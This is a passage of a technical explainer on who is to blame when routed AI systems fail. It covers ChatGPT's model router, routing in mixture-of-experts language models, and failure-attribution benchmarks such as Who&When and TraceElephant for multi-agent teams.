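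The table treats each model's result as fixed, but a language model can answer a question well once and badly the next time. A successful retry with the reasoning model therefore doesn't prove that the router chose badly, because the fast model might have succeeded on a second attempt too. Running the query several times on each model would be a fairer test.

Luck can also make an oracle router look better than any real router could be. Suppose ten models independently choose answers at random on a multiple-choice question with four options. The chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. If a benchmark runs each model once, it will usually count this question as solvable and a wrong answer from the router's chosen model as a routing error.

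Success probabilities avoid this mistake. For each query, let p(best) be the highest probability of success among the available models and p(chosen) the probability for the model that the router picked. Then

failure rate = average of [1 − p(best)] + average of [p(best) − p(chosen)]

In the guessing example, both probabilities are 25%, so the router's share is zero. When every probability is 0 or 1, the formula reduces to the earlier one. However, this version no longer assigns each failure to one group. If the fast model succeeds on a query 60% of the time and the reasoning model 90%, choosing the fast model adds 30 percentage points to the risk of failure, but a particular wrong answer might have occurred with either model.

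### The right route depends on the available models

In the invented example, the working router sends the fast model 50 queries that only the reasoning model would solve. OpenAI could prevent all 50 failures either by changing the router or by improving the fast model, as in the captioning section's cases with an interaction of −1. It seems natural to call these router errors, but doing so treats the models as fixed. A team responsible for the fast model could treat the router as fixed and count the same failures as its own.

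Adding a model can change how failures are split between the router and the models without changing any answers. Suppose OpenAI adds a third model that would solve 100 of the 160 queries that neither of the other two can solve, but the router never uses it. The failure rate stays at 22%, but the share of queries that no model can solve falls from 16% to 6%. Although the router makes the same choices as before, 100 more of them now count as mistakes, so its share rises from 6% to 16%.

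Conversely, removing a model can turn a routing error into a coverage gap, where no available model can solve the query. From August 12, Plus subscribers could send GPT-5 Thinking 3,000 messages a week before a smaller version took over. Once a subscriber reaches that limit, the router can no longer choose the full reasoning model. If it then sends the fast model a query that only the full reasoning model can solve, the failure is a coverage gap rather than a routing error.

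OpenAI changed one of its routes for this kind of reason. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the router had been sending conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models. In October 2025, OpenAI updated the fast model, GPT-5 Instant, and judged that it now handled these conversations as well as GPT-5 Thinking did. OpenAI then began sending them to GPT-5 Instant, which replied faster but would have been a worse choice before the update.

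An oracle is also a harsh standard for a router because it chooses using the outcome of every answer, whereas a real router has to choose before any model has answered. Two arithmetic problems may look equally easy, yet the fast model may fail only one of them. Some of the 6% in the example could therefore be impossible for any practical router to eliminate, so the second term is best read as an upper bound on the improvement from better routing.

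### Routing-induced and coverage-induced failures

Mars (2026), in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, makes a similar distinction, starting from transitive expert error. This means applying sound expertise to a problem that resembles the expert's field but works differently. Mars's main human example is the physicists and mathematicians who used methods from physics to price financial derivatives before the 2008 crash. The equations looked alike, but traders, unlike particles, react to models of their behavior.

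Mars argues that routed AI systems can make the same mistake in two ways. In a routing-induced failure, a suitable expert exists, but the router chooses another because the question superficially resembles that expert's subject. For example, "How does the net handle sudden increases in load?" might be about fishing, but the words "net" and "load" could lead the router to choose a computer science expert, which would confidently explain network traffic. In a coverage-induced failure, no suitable expert exists, so the router has to choose an unsuitable one. If a system has no economics expert, a question about why an online marketplace becomes more valuable as it gains users might go to an expert in computer networks or graph theory.

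These categories only roughly match the two terms of the failure rate. Mars's categories depend on whether an expert is suited to the problem, while the table's depend on whether the expert's answer would be good. Suppose a tax question goes to the tax expert, which gets it wrong, and the chemistry expert would have guessed correctly. In the table, this is a failure that rerouting would prevent, but Mars would not call it routing-induced, because the router chose the suitable expert. Mars also leaves out some failures, including random errors from insufficient training.

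Mars has not tested this conceptual distinction. The paper presents no new empirical results and describes its examples of AI failures as theoretical illustrations. It does cite experiments by other researchers, one of which compared two ways of adapting a trained model to a particular task. On average, retraining the whole model gave 2% higher accuracy on familiar data than training only a final layer, but 7% lower accuracy on unfamiliar data. Such results make it plausible that heavier specialization can reduce a model's accuracy outside its field, but they don't establish how often a router is at fault.

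Mars also proposes signs for telling the two kinds of failure apart, but these seem less convincing than the definitions. Disagreement between experts appears as a sign of both, and so does agreement on a wrong answer, since several experts may misread a question in the same way. The remaining sign is the router's similarity scores, which Mars expects to be low for every expert when there is a coverage gap. But Mars also warns that these scores can reflect shared vocabulary, which is what misleads the router. Running every expert and grading the answers would be more reliable, but it requires someone who can recognize a good answer.

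The distinction is still useful for choosing a repair. A better router can help only if a suitable expert exists. For a coverage gap, Mars recommends that the system decline to answer or admit its uncertainty, and adding a new expert would also work. The paper also predicts that experts will disagree more often on questions that people independently judge to be on the border between fields, which would be fairly easy to test.

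### What became of the router

OpenAI has since withdrawn most automatic switching from ChatGPT's consumer plans.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| August 12, 2025 | Users can choose Auto, Fast or Thinking |
| December 11, 2025 | OpenAI ends automatic switching to the reasoning model on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan |
| March 17, 2026 | On paid plans with the new model menu, automatic switching moves to a "Configure" menu |
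| September 14, 2026 | OpenAI ends automatic switching from Instant to Thinking on the Plus and Pro plans, but keeps switching for safety purposes |

In December, OpenAI said it was making the change to "maximize choice". The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* argues that OpenAI should have taught people that a faster answer is often a worse one. Without the router, the user has to choose the model. If someone leaves ChatGPT on its fast default for a problem that only the reasoning model would solve, the failure still belongs to the second term of the formula, but there is no router to repair. OpenAI could change the default, or the user could learn when to override it.

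The remaining switching can be hard to see. In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the safety router could move a sensitive conversation to another model for individual messages, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. Recording one model for the whole conversation would therefore be too coarse. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* says that ChatGPT can add reasoning automatically while "Instant" remains selected. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* notes that when Instant sent a request to Thinking, a short stretch of reasoning might not appear on screen. Visible reasoning was therefore evidence that a request had gone to Thinking, but its absence was only weak evidence that Instant had handled the request itself.

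A useful route label has to record how much reasoning the system allowed as well as which model it used, because the amount can change while the model name stays the same. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI deliberately shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on problems at two of its settings. By mistake, it also shortened the time at a third, called "Extended", and did not restore it until February 4. Until then, a user could choose the same model and setting as before and get less reasoning. Choosing the model manually bypassed the router, so anyone considering only the router and the model would have blamed the model rather than the shortened reasoning time.

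According to the system card, OpenAI planned to combine the fast and reasoning abilities in a single model. GPT-5.1 Instant, released in November 2025, moved toward this by doing a little reasoning itself on harder questions. When one model both decides how much to reason and writes the answer, its name no longer indicates how much reasoning it chose to do.

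## Routers and experts inside a language model: testing the routes not taken

A ChatGPT user who doubted the router could retry a question on one other model. With an open-weight mixture-of-experts model, anyone can send any token to any set of experts by making a small change to the program. In May 2026, Yoon and colleagues did this to check whether trained routers choose experts well.

### What one layer computes

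For each token, a mixture-of-experts layer receives a list of numbers, h, which represents the token in its context. *Router Drift Control* (2026), a paper on training such models by reinforcement learning, gives the standard calculation:

1. The router computes a score for every expert e, zₑ = wₑ · h + bₑ, where wₑ and bₑ are learned.
2. The layer selects the set S of the k experts with the highest scores.
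3. Each selected expert gets a weight, gₑ = exp(zₑ) / Σ exp(zᵢ), where the sum covers the experts in S.
4. The output is the weighted sum of the selected experts' outputs, o = Σ gₑ Eₑ(h).

The formula in step 3, called a softmax, makes the weights positive and makes them add up to one. Some models compute the softmax over all the experts before selecting, so the selected experts' weights add up to less than one. Sakthivel, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Launch-Bound and Substitutable* that the open model OLMoE-1B-7B does this, while Qwen3-30B-A3B rescales the weights after selection.

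In an invented example, a layer has three experts and k = 2, and each expert outputs a single number. For one token, experts A, B and C have scores of 2, 2 and 1 and would output 4, 6 and 10. The ideal output is 10. The layer runs A and B with equal weights and outputs 5. If it had run B and C, with weights of about 0.73 and 0.27, it would have output about 7.1.

### What inputs and outputs reveal

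Suppose someone can observe a layer's inputs and outputs but not its parameters. Statisticians call the parameters identifiable if no other values would produce the same outputs for every input. A softmax router's parameters are not quite identifiable, because adding the same number c to every score multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction in step 3 by exp(c), which cancels. Scores of 102, 102 and 101 therefore give the same selection and the same weights as 2, 2 and 1. *On Bayesian Softmax-Gated Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Bariletto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) removes the ambiguity by fixing one expert's router parameters at zero, so that the other scores are relative to that expert's.

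The numbering of the experts is also arbitrary, since swapping A and B along with their router parameters doesn't change the output. The router's weights can be recovered only if the experts differ from one another. If A and B computed the same function, weighting them 50/50 or 90/10 would produce the same output, so no amount of data could show which weights the router used.

Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, prove that for a layer that runs every expert, the only ambiguities are a common shift and a renumbering, if the experts are distinct and the router's weights meet a technical condition. They treat each expert as a black box and ignore ambiguities inside it. For a layer that runs only the top k experts, with k greater than one, they need stronger conditions and get a weaker result. The data then determine each expert's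 behavior only on inputs for which the router selects it.

In the invented layer, C could output 10 or 1,000 for this token and the layer would still output 5. Someone who sees only inputs and outputs therefore can't determine what the other route would have produced, even with unlimited data.

### Router errors that resemble expert errors

Parameters can be identifiable in principle and still very hard to estimate. Nguyen, Ho and Rinaldo (2024), in *On Least Square Estimation in Softmax Gating Mixture of Experts*, show how this happens when each expert is a straight line. With a single input x, one expert contributes

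F(x) = exp(βx) · (ax + b)

to the top of the softmax fraction, where β belongs to the router and a and b belong to the expert. The derivative of F with respect to a is x · exp(βx). Differentiating F with respect to b and then β also gives x · exp(βx). A change to the expert's slope therefore has the same effect on the output as a certain joint change to the router and the expert's intercept.

This matters most when the fitted model has more experts than the process that generated the data. Two fitted experts can then jointly approximate one true expert, with errors in their routers and intercepts almost exactly canceling errors in their slopes. The whole model predicts well even though its individual parameters are wrong. In the 2024 analysis, the error of the whole function shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations. The parameter errors shrink more slowly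 than any power of n, possibly only as fast as 1/log n. At these rates, going from 10,000 observations to a million would reduce the function's error by about 90% and the parameter errors by about a third.

Both the type of expert and the type of router affect how hard the experts are to estimate. Neural-network experts with common activation functions such as tanh or GELU avoid this coupling, and researchers can estimate them much faster. In *Sigmoid Gating is More Sample Efficient than Softmax Gating* (2024), the same three researchers find that estimating the experts takes less data if the router computes each expert's weight separately instead of dividing a fixed total among them.

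Surplus experts remain a problem even in a more favorable statistical model. Do, Mai and colleagues (2026) assume in *Dendrograms of Mixing Measures for Softmax-Gated Gaussian Mixture of Experts* that each expert's output has random noise of a known form. When two fitted experts share one true expert, the guaranteed bound on the error in the router's slopes shrinks like n to the power −1/8, where n is the sample size, ignoring a logarithmic factor. Halving the bound takes about 256 times as much data, compared with four times at the usual rate. They merge near-duplicate experts after fitting, which restores the usual rate.

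These theorems concern small models fitted to data from a known kind of source, so their rates don't carry over to a language model with thousands of experts. But they give reason to doubt that a reconstruction must divide the work correctly between router and experts just because it reproduces the system's outputs.

### Parameters are not faults

A developer who has the weights can read every parameter instead of estimating it. But the weights don't specify correct behavior, so they can't settle whether the router was at fault for a particular token. Some things that the data can't identify are irrelevant to faults. For example, adding the same amount to every expert's score never changes a route, so it can't cause a bad one.

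In the example of router R and experts A and B, routing could be judged by domain, because R was supposed to send queries in A's domain to A. Experts inside a language model may not have domains of that kind. *RouterInterp* (2026) presents evidence that each expert specializes in a scattered collection of narrow features rather than one coherent subject. If so, an engineer can't write a rule such as "A handles chemistry" and count how often the router breaks it.

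Yoon and colleagues judge routes by their results instead of by domains. They count a route as good if it does at least as well as other routes that use the same number of experts. Anyone who can run the alternative routes can apply this standard without a theory of what the experts are for.

### Thirty-two alternatives per token

*When Are Experts Misrouted?* covers four open models: Qwen3-30B-A3B, GPT-OSS-20B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and OLMoE-1B-7B. The researchers had each model write solutions to hard problems, mostly in mathematics, and kept those with correct final answers. They then went through these solutions token by token, with all the model's weights frozen.

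At each token, the researchers took the 32 experts with the highest router scores in one layer, added random noise to the scores, and selected the new top k. They repeated this to get 32 alternative routes. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, where k is 8, 32 experts can form about 10.5 million sets of eight, so the 32 routes were a small sample. For each route, they recomputed the experts' weights, ran the layer, and recorded the probability the model then gave to the next token of the correct solution. They counted a route as better if this probability was higher.

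The researchers labeled tokens confident, ambiguous or fragile, from highest to lowest average probability across the sampled routes. In the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, 6.9% of tokens were fragile. On these, the router's choice gave the next token an average probability of 40.2%, compared with 60.6% for the best route tried. The router's choice was the best of the 33 routes for only 0.8% of fragile tokens, whereas picking a route at random would find the best about 3% of the time.

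On confident tokens, the router's choice ranked first far more often, but the choice hardly mattered because nearly every route gave a probability close to 100%. The other three models showed the same pattern.

### Choosing the best route in hindsight

Some gap on fragile tokens was inevitable, because the best of the 33 routes can never score below the router's own, which is one of them. Whether the 20-point gap is strong evidence of bad routing depends on how large the gap would be if the router had no fault.

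Suppose the model can continue a solution equally well with "so" or "thus", and its own route gives each word a 50% probability. Some alternative routes give "so" 60% and "thus" 40%, and others do the reverse. Whichever word the model writes, some alternative route gave it 60%. The router's choice therefore always scores 10 points below the best route in the comparison, even though none of the alternatives is better at the task.

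This could also explain how the router's choice can be the best route less often than a random pick. The router's route is the one without added noise, so its result may tend to lie near the middle of the range, while the best result is at one extreme. The researchers' later measurements on fragile tokens fit this explanation. The router's choice was among the top five routes 11.2% of the time, below the 15% expected by chance, but among the top ten 37.2% of the time, above the expected 30%. A router that was worse than random would more likely fall below chance on both measures.

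A standard result in information theory gives a more general reason for caution. When a model samples text from its own probabilities, no alternative route chosen without seeing the next token can give that text a lower average loss (the negative logarithm of a token's probability) than the route that produced it. An alternative can have a lower loss on individual tokens, but it can be reliably picked out only after those tokens are known. Keeping only correct solutions weakens this argument, because the remaining text favors tokens that lead to right answers, and a better router might have favored them in advance. The comparison alone can't determine how much of the 20 points reflects such foresight.

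Yoon and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, writing that their measure may overstate the room for improvement when the word in the solution was itself a lucky sample. They also used only correct solutions, so they never examined a failure. They found words that the model nearly didn't write when it reached a right answer, and these may or may not resemble the words that lead it to a wrong one.

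### Why training leaves other routes untested

The researchers trace the weakness on fragile tokens to the way routers learn. During training, a program calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then changes the parameters in the direction that reduces it. For the router scores, with the layer's input held fixed, the formulas above give

∂L/∂zₑ = gₑ · (∂L/∂o) · (Eₑ(h) − o) for an expert in S, and 0 for any other expert,

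where L is the loss. The bracket compares the expert's output with the layer's output, so training raises the scores of selected experts that pull the result in a helpful direction and lowers the scores of the others. It never calculates Eₑ(h) for an expert outside S.

Suppose the invented layer's loss is the squared distance from the ideal output, (o − 10)². The formula gives a derivative of +5 for A's score, −5 for B's and 0 for C's. Training therefore lowers A's score and raises B's, because B's output of 6 is closer to 10 than A's output of 4. C's score does not change, even though C would have output 10.

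If the same step is repeated often enough, A's score will fall below C's, and the layer will select C by accident. *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes routers as improving "only through indirect trial-and-error". But training also adjusts the experts. The same calculation raises the outputs of both A and B, which may reach 10 before the layer ever selects C. Gradient training makes small changes to every parameter that contributed to the error, without determining whether the router or the expert was at fault.

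In models that compute the softmax before selecting, C's score appears in the denominator, so it can receive a gradient. But that gradient doesn't depend on what C would have output, since raising C's score only shrinks the contributions of A and B. The calculation also treats the selected set as fixed, so, as *Router Drift Control* points out, the derivatives hold only where a small change in the scores would not alter the selection.

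Developers usually add a second training term that spreads tokens evenly across experts. A common version is proportional to Σ fᵢpᵢ, where fᵢ is the fraction of the work that expert i receives and pᵢ is its average router probability. This term can raise the score of an underused expert such as C. Yoon and colleagues show that the term's gradient depends only on router probabilities and usage, so its effect on C's score is the same whether C would have output 10 or 1,000.

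One remedy is to run more experts during training, but this gives up the computational savings that make the design attractive. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) describes a "straight-through" method, which ignores the selection step when calculating gradients so that every expert's routing weight receives one. *Sparse Backpropagation for MoE Training* (2023) notes that this method needs the outputs of all the experts, and proposes an approximation that needs only one expert's output.

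Reinforcement learning can test other routes with less extra computation, because the model already writes many practice answers. *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds noise to the routing while the model writes, records which experts ran, and uses the same experts again when calculating the updates. These updates train experts that the router would normally not have chosen, based on whether the answer succeeded. Each attempt still tests only one route per token, and a single reward covers thousands of routing choices, so it provides little information about any one choice.

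### Retraining one router

If better routes are recognizable in advance, a router should be able to learn to choose them. Yoon and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B by retraining only the last layer's router, which holds about 0.001% of the model's parameters.

For each model, the training data were a little over 2,000 correct solutions to problems from the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. The method used only tokens to which the current route gave a probability below about 90%. For each of these tokens, it sampled alternative routes. If the best alternative gave the token a higher probability than the current route did, training raised the scores of the experts found only in that alternative and lowered the scores of those found only in the current route. Training gave more weight to larger improvements.

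The test used 60 problems from AIME and 30 from HMMT, two other mathematics competitions. Each model generated 160 answers per problem, with ordinary routing and no search for better routes. The researchers estimated pass@K, the chance that at least one of K answers is correct. The retrained models did slightly better at most values of K, and the 95% uncertainty bands did not overlap at some values of K. Yoon and colleagues present this as a minimal check that better routing is possible, not as a way to improve models.

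They also measured how the new router behaved on solutions written by the original model. Each cell below gives the figure before and after retraining.

| | Confident tokens | Ambiguous tokens | Fragile tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tokens | 73.2% → 74.5% | 17.0% → 16.0% | 9.8% → 9.6% |
| Router's choice was the best tried | 42.7% → 27.0% | 1.2% → 2.4% | 0.6% → 1.9% |
| Probability under the router's choice | 99.5% → 99.4% | 77.2% → 77.7% | 37.5% → 35.0% |
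| Probability under the best route tried | 99.8% → 99.8% | 88.1% → 89.2% | 56.6% → 56.8% |

After retraining, the router chose the best route on fragile tokens more often than before, but still less often than chance. The probability that its chosen route gave to the next token fell on this group. That drop may be partly an effect of sorting, since a token's group depends on the sampled routes and the groups therefore contained slightly different tokens before and after retraining. Averaged over all three groups, the probability stayed at roughly 90%. Retraining the router therefore closed very little of the 20-point gap, at least with this method and this much training.

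The gains on the competition problems are better evidence than the gap, because the router chose before anyone knew the answer. However, the uncertainty bands reflect the randomness of the 160 answers per problem but not the choice of 90 problems, and the settings list a single random seed for the retraining. The gains may also have come from the training data, since training almost any part of a model on its own correct solutions may make it somewhat better at similar problems. Training the same router on the same solutions in the ordinary way, without comparing routes, would show how much the comparison contributed.

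### Errors that a better expert would also prevent

If rerouting turns a wrong answer into a right one, the router could have prevented the error using the experts it had. Yoon and colleagues similarly conclude from their retraining test that rerouting alone could remove part of the high loss on hard tokens. But, as with ChatGPT's router, a better expert might also have prevented the error. In the invented layer, either replacing A with C or training A to output 14 instead of 4 brings the output closer to 10.

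Developers can improve the experts instead. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) describes a training method that prepares experts for plausible but imperfect routing. To test it, the researchers replaced each token's top k experts with k experts from the middle of the router's ranking. They also compared the experts with those of a conventionally trained model and found the largest improvement among experts that receive a middling share of the traffic, which a router would probably pick when it narrowly misses the best choice. The experts remained specialized and, if anything, became more closely tied to particular domains. The model was small, with 290 million parameters, so the work shows that repairing the experts is possible in principle, but not that it would fix the fragile tokens in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

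A failed attempt at rerouting is no more conclusive. Thirty-two samples can miss a good route among 10.5 million. The experiments also changed only one layer at a time, and changing the routes in two layers might fix an error that no single-layer change could. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 such layers, and changing the route in an early layer alters the input to every later router. Yoon and colleagues leave open whether faults in different layers add up or cancel.

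### Swapping routes between two models

Attribution is easier when a second model defines what the router and the experts should have done. When developers compress a model by storing its weights with less precision, the original model provides that standard. The compressed model's predictions are slightly worse, partly because its experts compute less accurately and partly because small errors in the router's scores change which experts it selects.

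Sakthivel and colleagues tested how much of the quality OLMoE-1B-7B loses under compression comes from changed routes rather than less precise weights. Reducing the weights from 16 bits to 4 changed, on average, about half an expert out of the eight selected for each token. When the team made the original, full-precision model follow the compressed model's recorded routes, this reproduced only 2.7% of the loss in quality. As a control, they replayed the original model's own routes to check that the replay procedure did no damage itself. They conclude that the experts are largely interchangeable.

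That is compatible with a minority of tokens being fragile, because the route hardly matters for most tokens and they dominate the average. Compression also changes the route much less than random sampling does, and it probably swaps experts whose scores were almost tied.

The changed routes and the inaccurate experts may interact, so inaccurate experts alone might not cause the 97.3% that remains after the 2.7%. Measuring the interaction also requires the opposite swap, in which the compressed model follows the original's routes. *EAC-MoE* (2025) reports both swaps for two other models, Mixtral-8x7B and Deepseek-moe-16b-base, compressed to 3 bits. By contrast with the earlier result, the compressed model's routes made the original model significantly worse, and the original's routes significantly improved the compressed one.

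The two studies differ in the models they used and the degree of compression. They may also differ in what they replayed. The 2025 experiment copied the experts' scores as well as their identities, so it carried over errors in both weighting and selection. Whether "the route" includes the weights is a matter of definition, but including them could attribute part of the failure to the router instead of the experts.

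## Records of language-model agent teams: how much must be seen to find the fault

Components in a team of language-model agents mostly exchange ordinary text, unlike the routes and expert outputs inside a mixture-of-experts model, which are lists of numbers. A developer can therefore read a failed agent run from beginning to end. Whether this reveals the fault depends on which parts of the run the system saved.

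### What a run leaves behind

Most research on this problem assumes that agents take turns. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) breaks each turn into three parts. First, a selection rule, often an orchestrator's decision, picks the next agent. The system then builds the input from that agent's standing instructions and some earlier messages. Finally, the agent produces an output, which may include a tool call, such as a web search. A complete record of the turn contains the agent's name (the route label), its input and its output.

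Their sample trace comes from a team planning a three-day trip to Walt Disney World. A planner divides up the request at step 1. A search agent looks up the theme parks at step 2 and the ticket types at step 3, where the search tool's results show that a standard ticket covers one park per day. The planner drafts an itinerary at step 4, a verifier approves it at step 5, and the planner sends it to the user at step 6.

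Many logs record only the agents' outputs. Suppose the planner had put two parks on one day with a standard ticket. An output-only log would show that the search agent had found the one-park rule, but not whether the planner received it. The log would be the same whether the planner ignored the rule or the system left it out of the planner's input. Similarly, a request log without route labels could not distinguish a faulty router from a faulty expert.

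### One agent and one step per failure

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the benchmark that most later work uses. It has 184 failed runs from 127 systems. In 126 of the runs, which have at most ten steps, a program called CaptainAgent assembled a team for each task. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team in which an orchestrator directs agents that do jobs such as browsing the web and reading files. These runs have between 5 and 130 steps.

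Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling each run with one responsible agent and one decisive error. To define a decisive error, let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾ be the run that would result from replacing agent i's mistake at step t with a correct action. The earlier steps stay the same and the later ones change in response. The mistake is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0.

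If several mistakes qualify, the label goes to the earliest.

The experts judged how the corrected run would have gone without executing it. The definition gave them limited guidance, because it requires the later actions to be "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this makes every later action right, so correcting even a harmless slip would seem to rescue the run. The experts instead looked for mistakes severe enough to have caused the failure. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that severity can be subjective, and each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels before the group discussed them.

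The 2025 paper tested three ways of using GPT-4o to find the decisive error. The model read the whole log at once, read it step by step and stopped at the first mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the error. Reading the whole log at once identified the responsible agent most accurately, at 53.5%, and reading step by step identified the step where the error occurred most accurately, at 14.2%. These figures are averaged over the two parts of the benchmark, and over runs with and without access to the task's correct answer. Random guessing would identify about 21% of the agents and 12% of the steps, so reading the whole log at once was worse than guessing at finding the step, at only about 9%.

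### Removing parts of the record

Chen and colleagues argue that the logs partly explain this low accuracy. After examining the 184 runs in Who&When, they estimated that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures from outputs alone. In one such case, they re-ran the system to recover the missing inputs, and having those inputs removed most of the ambiguity.

TraceElephant, released in April 2026, is a benchmark of 220 failed runs with much fuller records. CaptainAgent produced 85 of the runs, Magentic-One 91, and SWE-Agent 44. SWE-Agent is a single coding agent, but its planning, orchestration and tool-use modules count as separate components. A small program between each system and its language model saved every request and response. The records also include metadata, such as the agents' prompts and tools and the system's code.

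The researchers then removed parts of the record and measured how much accuracy fell. They tried two methods, both of which used GPT-4o and had access to the correct answer or the test results. One read everything at once. The other was an agent that could list all the outputs, open the input and output of any step, and submit a verdict when ready.

| Record available | Agentic method: component | Agentic method: step | All at once: component | All at once: step |
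|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% | 62% | 28% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% | 55% | 21% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% | 54% | 18% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% | 51% | 16% |

This is good evidence that the record itself matters, because the runs, the labels and the language model stay the same from row to row. Longer texts usually make the task harder for language models, so the inputs probably helped more than their added length hurt. The metadata and the inputs overlap. For the agentic method, removing the metadata lowers step accuracy by 7 points and removing the inputs lowers it by 11, but removing both lowers it by 13, less than the sum of 18. One likely reason is that an agent's prompt appears in both places.

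Without inputs and metadata, the agentic method's accuracy falls by 12 percentage points on the component and 13 on the step. The proportional loss is much larger for the step, since the method misses 43% of the steps it had identified correctly, compared with 18% of the components.

The responsible agent is easier to identify than the faulty step, partly because an agent usually acts many times, so a method can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent. Knowing the agents' roles also helps identify the responsible one. Agents that work with the outside world, for example by browsing websites or editing code, were responsible for roughly half of the failures in TraceElephant, so blaming the web agent is a fair guess even with little evidence. Finding the step at which the web agent went wrong requires its inputs, because one has to compare the information it had on each turn. People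 also find the step harder to identify. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the annotators' first independent labels agreed at 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, although they had the full traces.

Early mistakes are especially hard to locate. In Magentic-One's runs, step accuracy was 8% for decisive errors in the early phase and 52% in the late phase. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early mistake, such as giving a subtask to the wrong agent, may not become visible until later work fails. Orchestrators assign the subtasks, so they are likely to make the mistakes that are hardest to trace.

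TraceElephant also includes the software needed to re-run each system. A third method used this software to test up to three suspected steps. It re-ran the system up to each suspected step, changed the input to steer the agent away from the mistake, and checked whether the next three steps improved. This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%. The faulty step was correctly identified in about two more runs for each of the three systems, so the gain could be chance. The method did not continue to the end of the task because many runs fail for other reasons even after a correction. It therefore tests whether a step went wrong locally, but not whether correcting it would have made the run succeed.

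### Two rules for the same trace

TraceElephant uses a different rule from Who&When to choose the step. A variation on the Disney trip shows the difference. Suppose the search tool correctly returns the one-park rule at step 3, but the search agent invents a different one and reports that a standard ticket covers two parks per day. The planner relies on this and schedules two parks for one day. The verifier is supposed to check plans against the search results, which are in its input, but it approves the plan, and the planner sends it to the user. Assume the log records all of this.

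| Step | Agent | Action | Would correcting a mistake here rescue the run? | Can the run still succeed after this step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Search agent | Invents a ticket rule | Yes | Yes, if the verifier catches it |
| 4 | Planner | Schedules two parks for one day | No mistake, given its information | Yes, if the verifier catches it |
| 5 | Verifier | Approves the plan | Yes | No |
| 6 | Planner | Sends the approved plan | No mistake, given the approval | No |

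Who&When's rule selects the earliest mistake whose correction would rescue the run. That is step 3, so the search agent is responsible. TraceElephant's rule selects the earliest step after which failure is inevitable:

t* = min { t : every feasible continuation after step t fails }

That is step 5, so the verifier is responsible. Chen and colleagues also hold the verifier responsible in a similar case, in which it misses an invented fact, because the run was recoverable until that point.

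The two rules use the same evidence and match on every row of the table. They differ on whether a later check takes over responsibility for an earlier mistake, so further logging would not settle which agent to blame. If the team had no verifier and nobody else had the job of checking, TraceElephant's rule would also place the fault with the search agent, even though that agent had behaved in exactly the same way.

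The second rule also depends on what counts as a feasible continuation. The planner could have noticed the problem at step 6 by luck, so failure was not inevitable at step 5. To get a definite answer from the rule, we have to ignore such luck and assume that agents catch mistakes only when that is part of their role.

Under Reiter's theory, both agents would be diagnosed as faulty, though this is an inference, since neither benchmark uses the theory. The search agent's report contradicts the search results, and the verifier's approval contradicts what it was supposed to check. Each agent is a conflict set by itself, so the only minimal diagnosis contains both. The benchmarks require choosing one agent because each allows a single label per run. A developer repairing this team would probably want to fix both.

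*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a rule for runs that no single correction would fully rescue, which is to blame the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. In one Who&When run, the team had to find the character missing from a program in the language Unlambda. The web agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, the orchestrator passed them on unchecked at step 9, and the assistant made up a solution from them at step 12. Wang and colleagues judge that correcting step 8 or step 9 would have helped but would not have been enough, so they blame step 12.

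### Methods from August to October 2026

Recent methods find the decisive error much more often than those of 2025, mostly by working out how steps depend on one another. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) links each step to the earlier information it used, lists suspicious steps, and traces how each one affected the result. In one run, a team had to count the films that two rankings had in common. The web agent retrieved the rankings at step 12, the assistant compared them at step 16, and the team answered five at step 19. The correct answer was six. The retrieved table listed *Demon Slayer* tenth in one of the rankings, but the assistant had used the film just below it. DeFA identified step 16 as the decisive error, which matches the benchmark's label.

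In *BLADE*, Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) also trace dependencies, but then check whether the receiving agent used the information properly. This distinguishes an agent that introduced an error from one that passed it on. On the four sets of runs where they tested the two parts separately, tracing alone gave mixed results, but adding the checks raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 points.

Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, trace how errors spread and look for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *ASCon*, train a small neural network on labelled runs instead of asking a language model to reason about each one.

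| Method | Published | Benchmark | Component | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | August | TracerTraj | 81.0% | 63.3% |
| Jiang and colleagues | August | Who&When, without retraining | 45.7% | 20.1% |
| Jiang and colleagues, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | August | Who&When | 67.4% | 43.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | September | Who&When, CaptainAgent runs | Not reported | 53.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | September | Who&When, Magentic-One runs | Not reported | 24.1% |
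| Liao and colleagues | October | Who&When, CaptainAgent runs | 66.7% | 50.0% |
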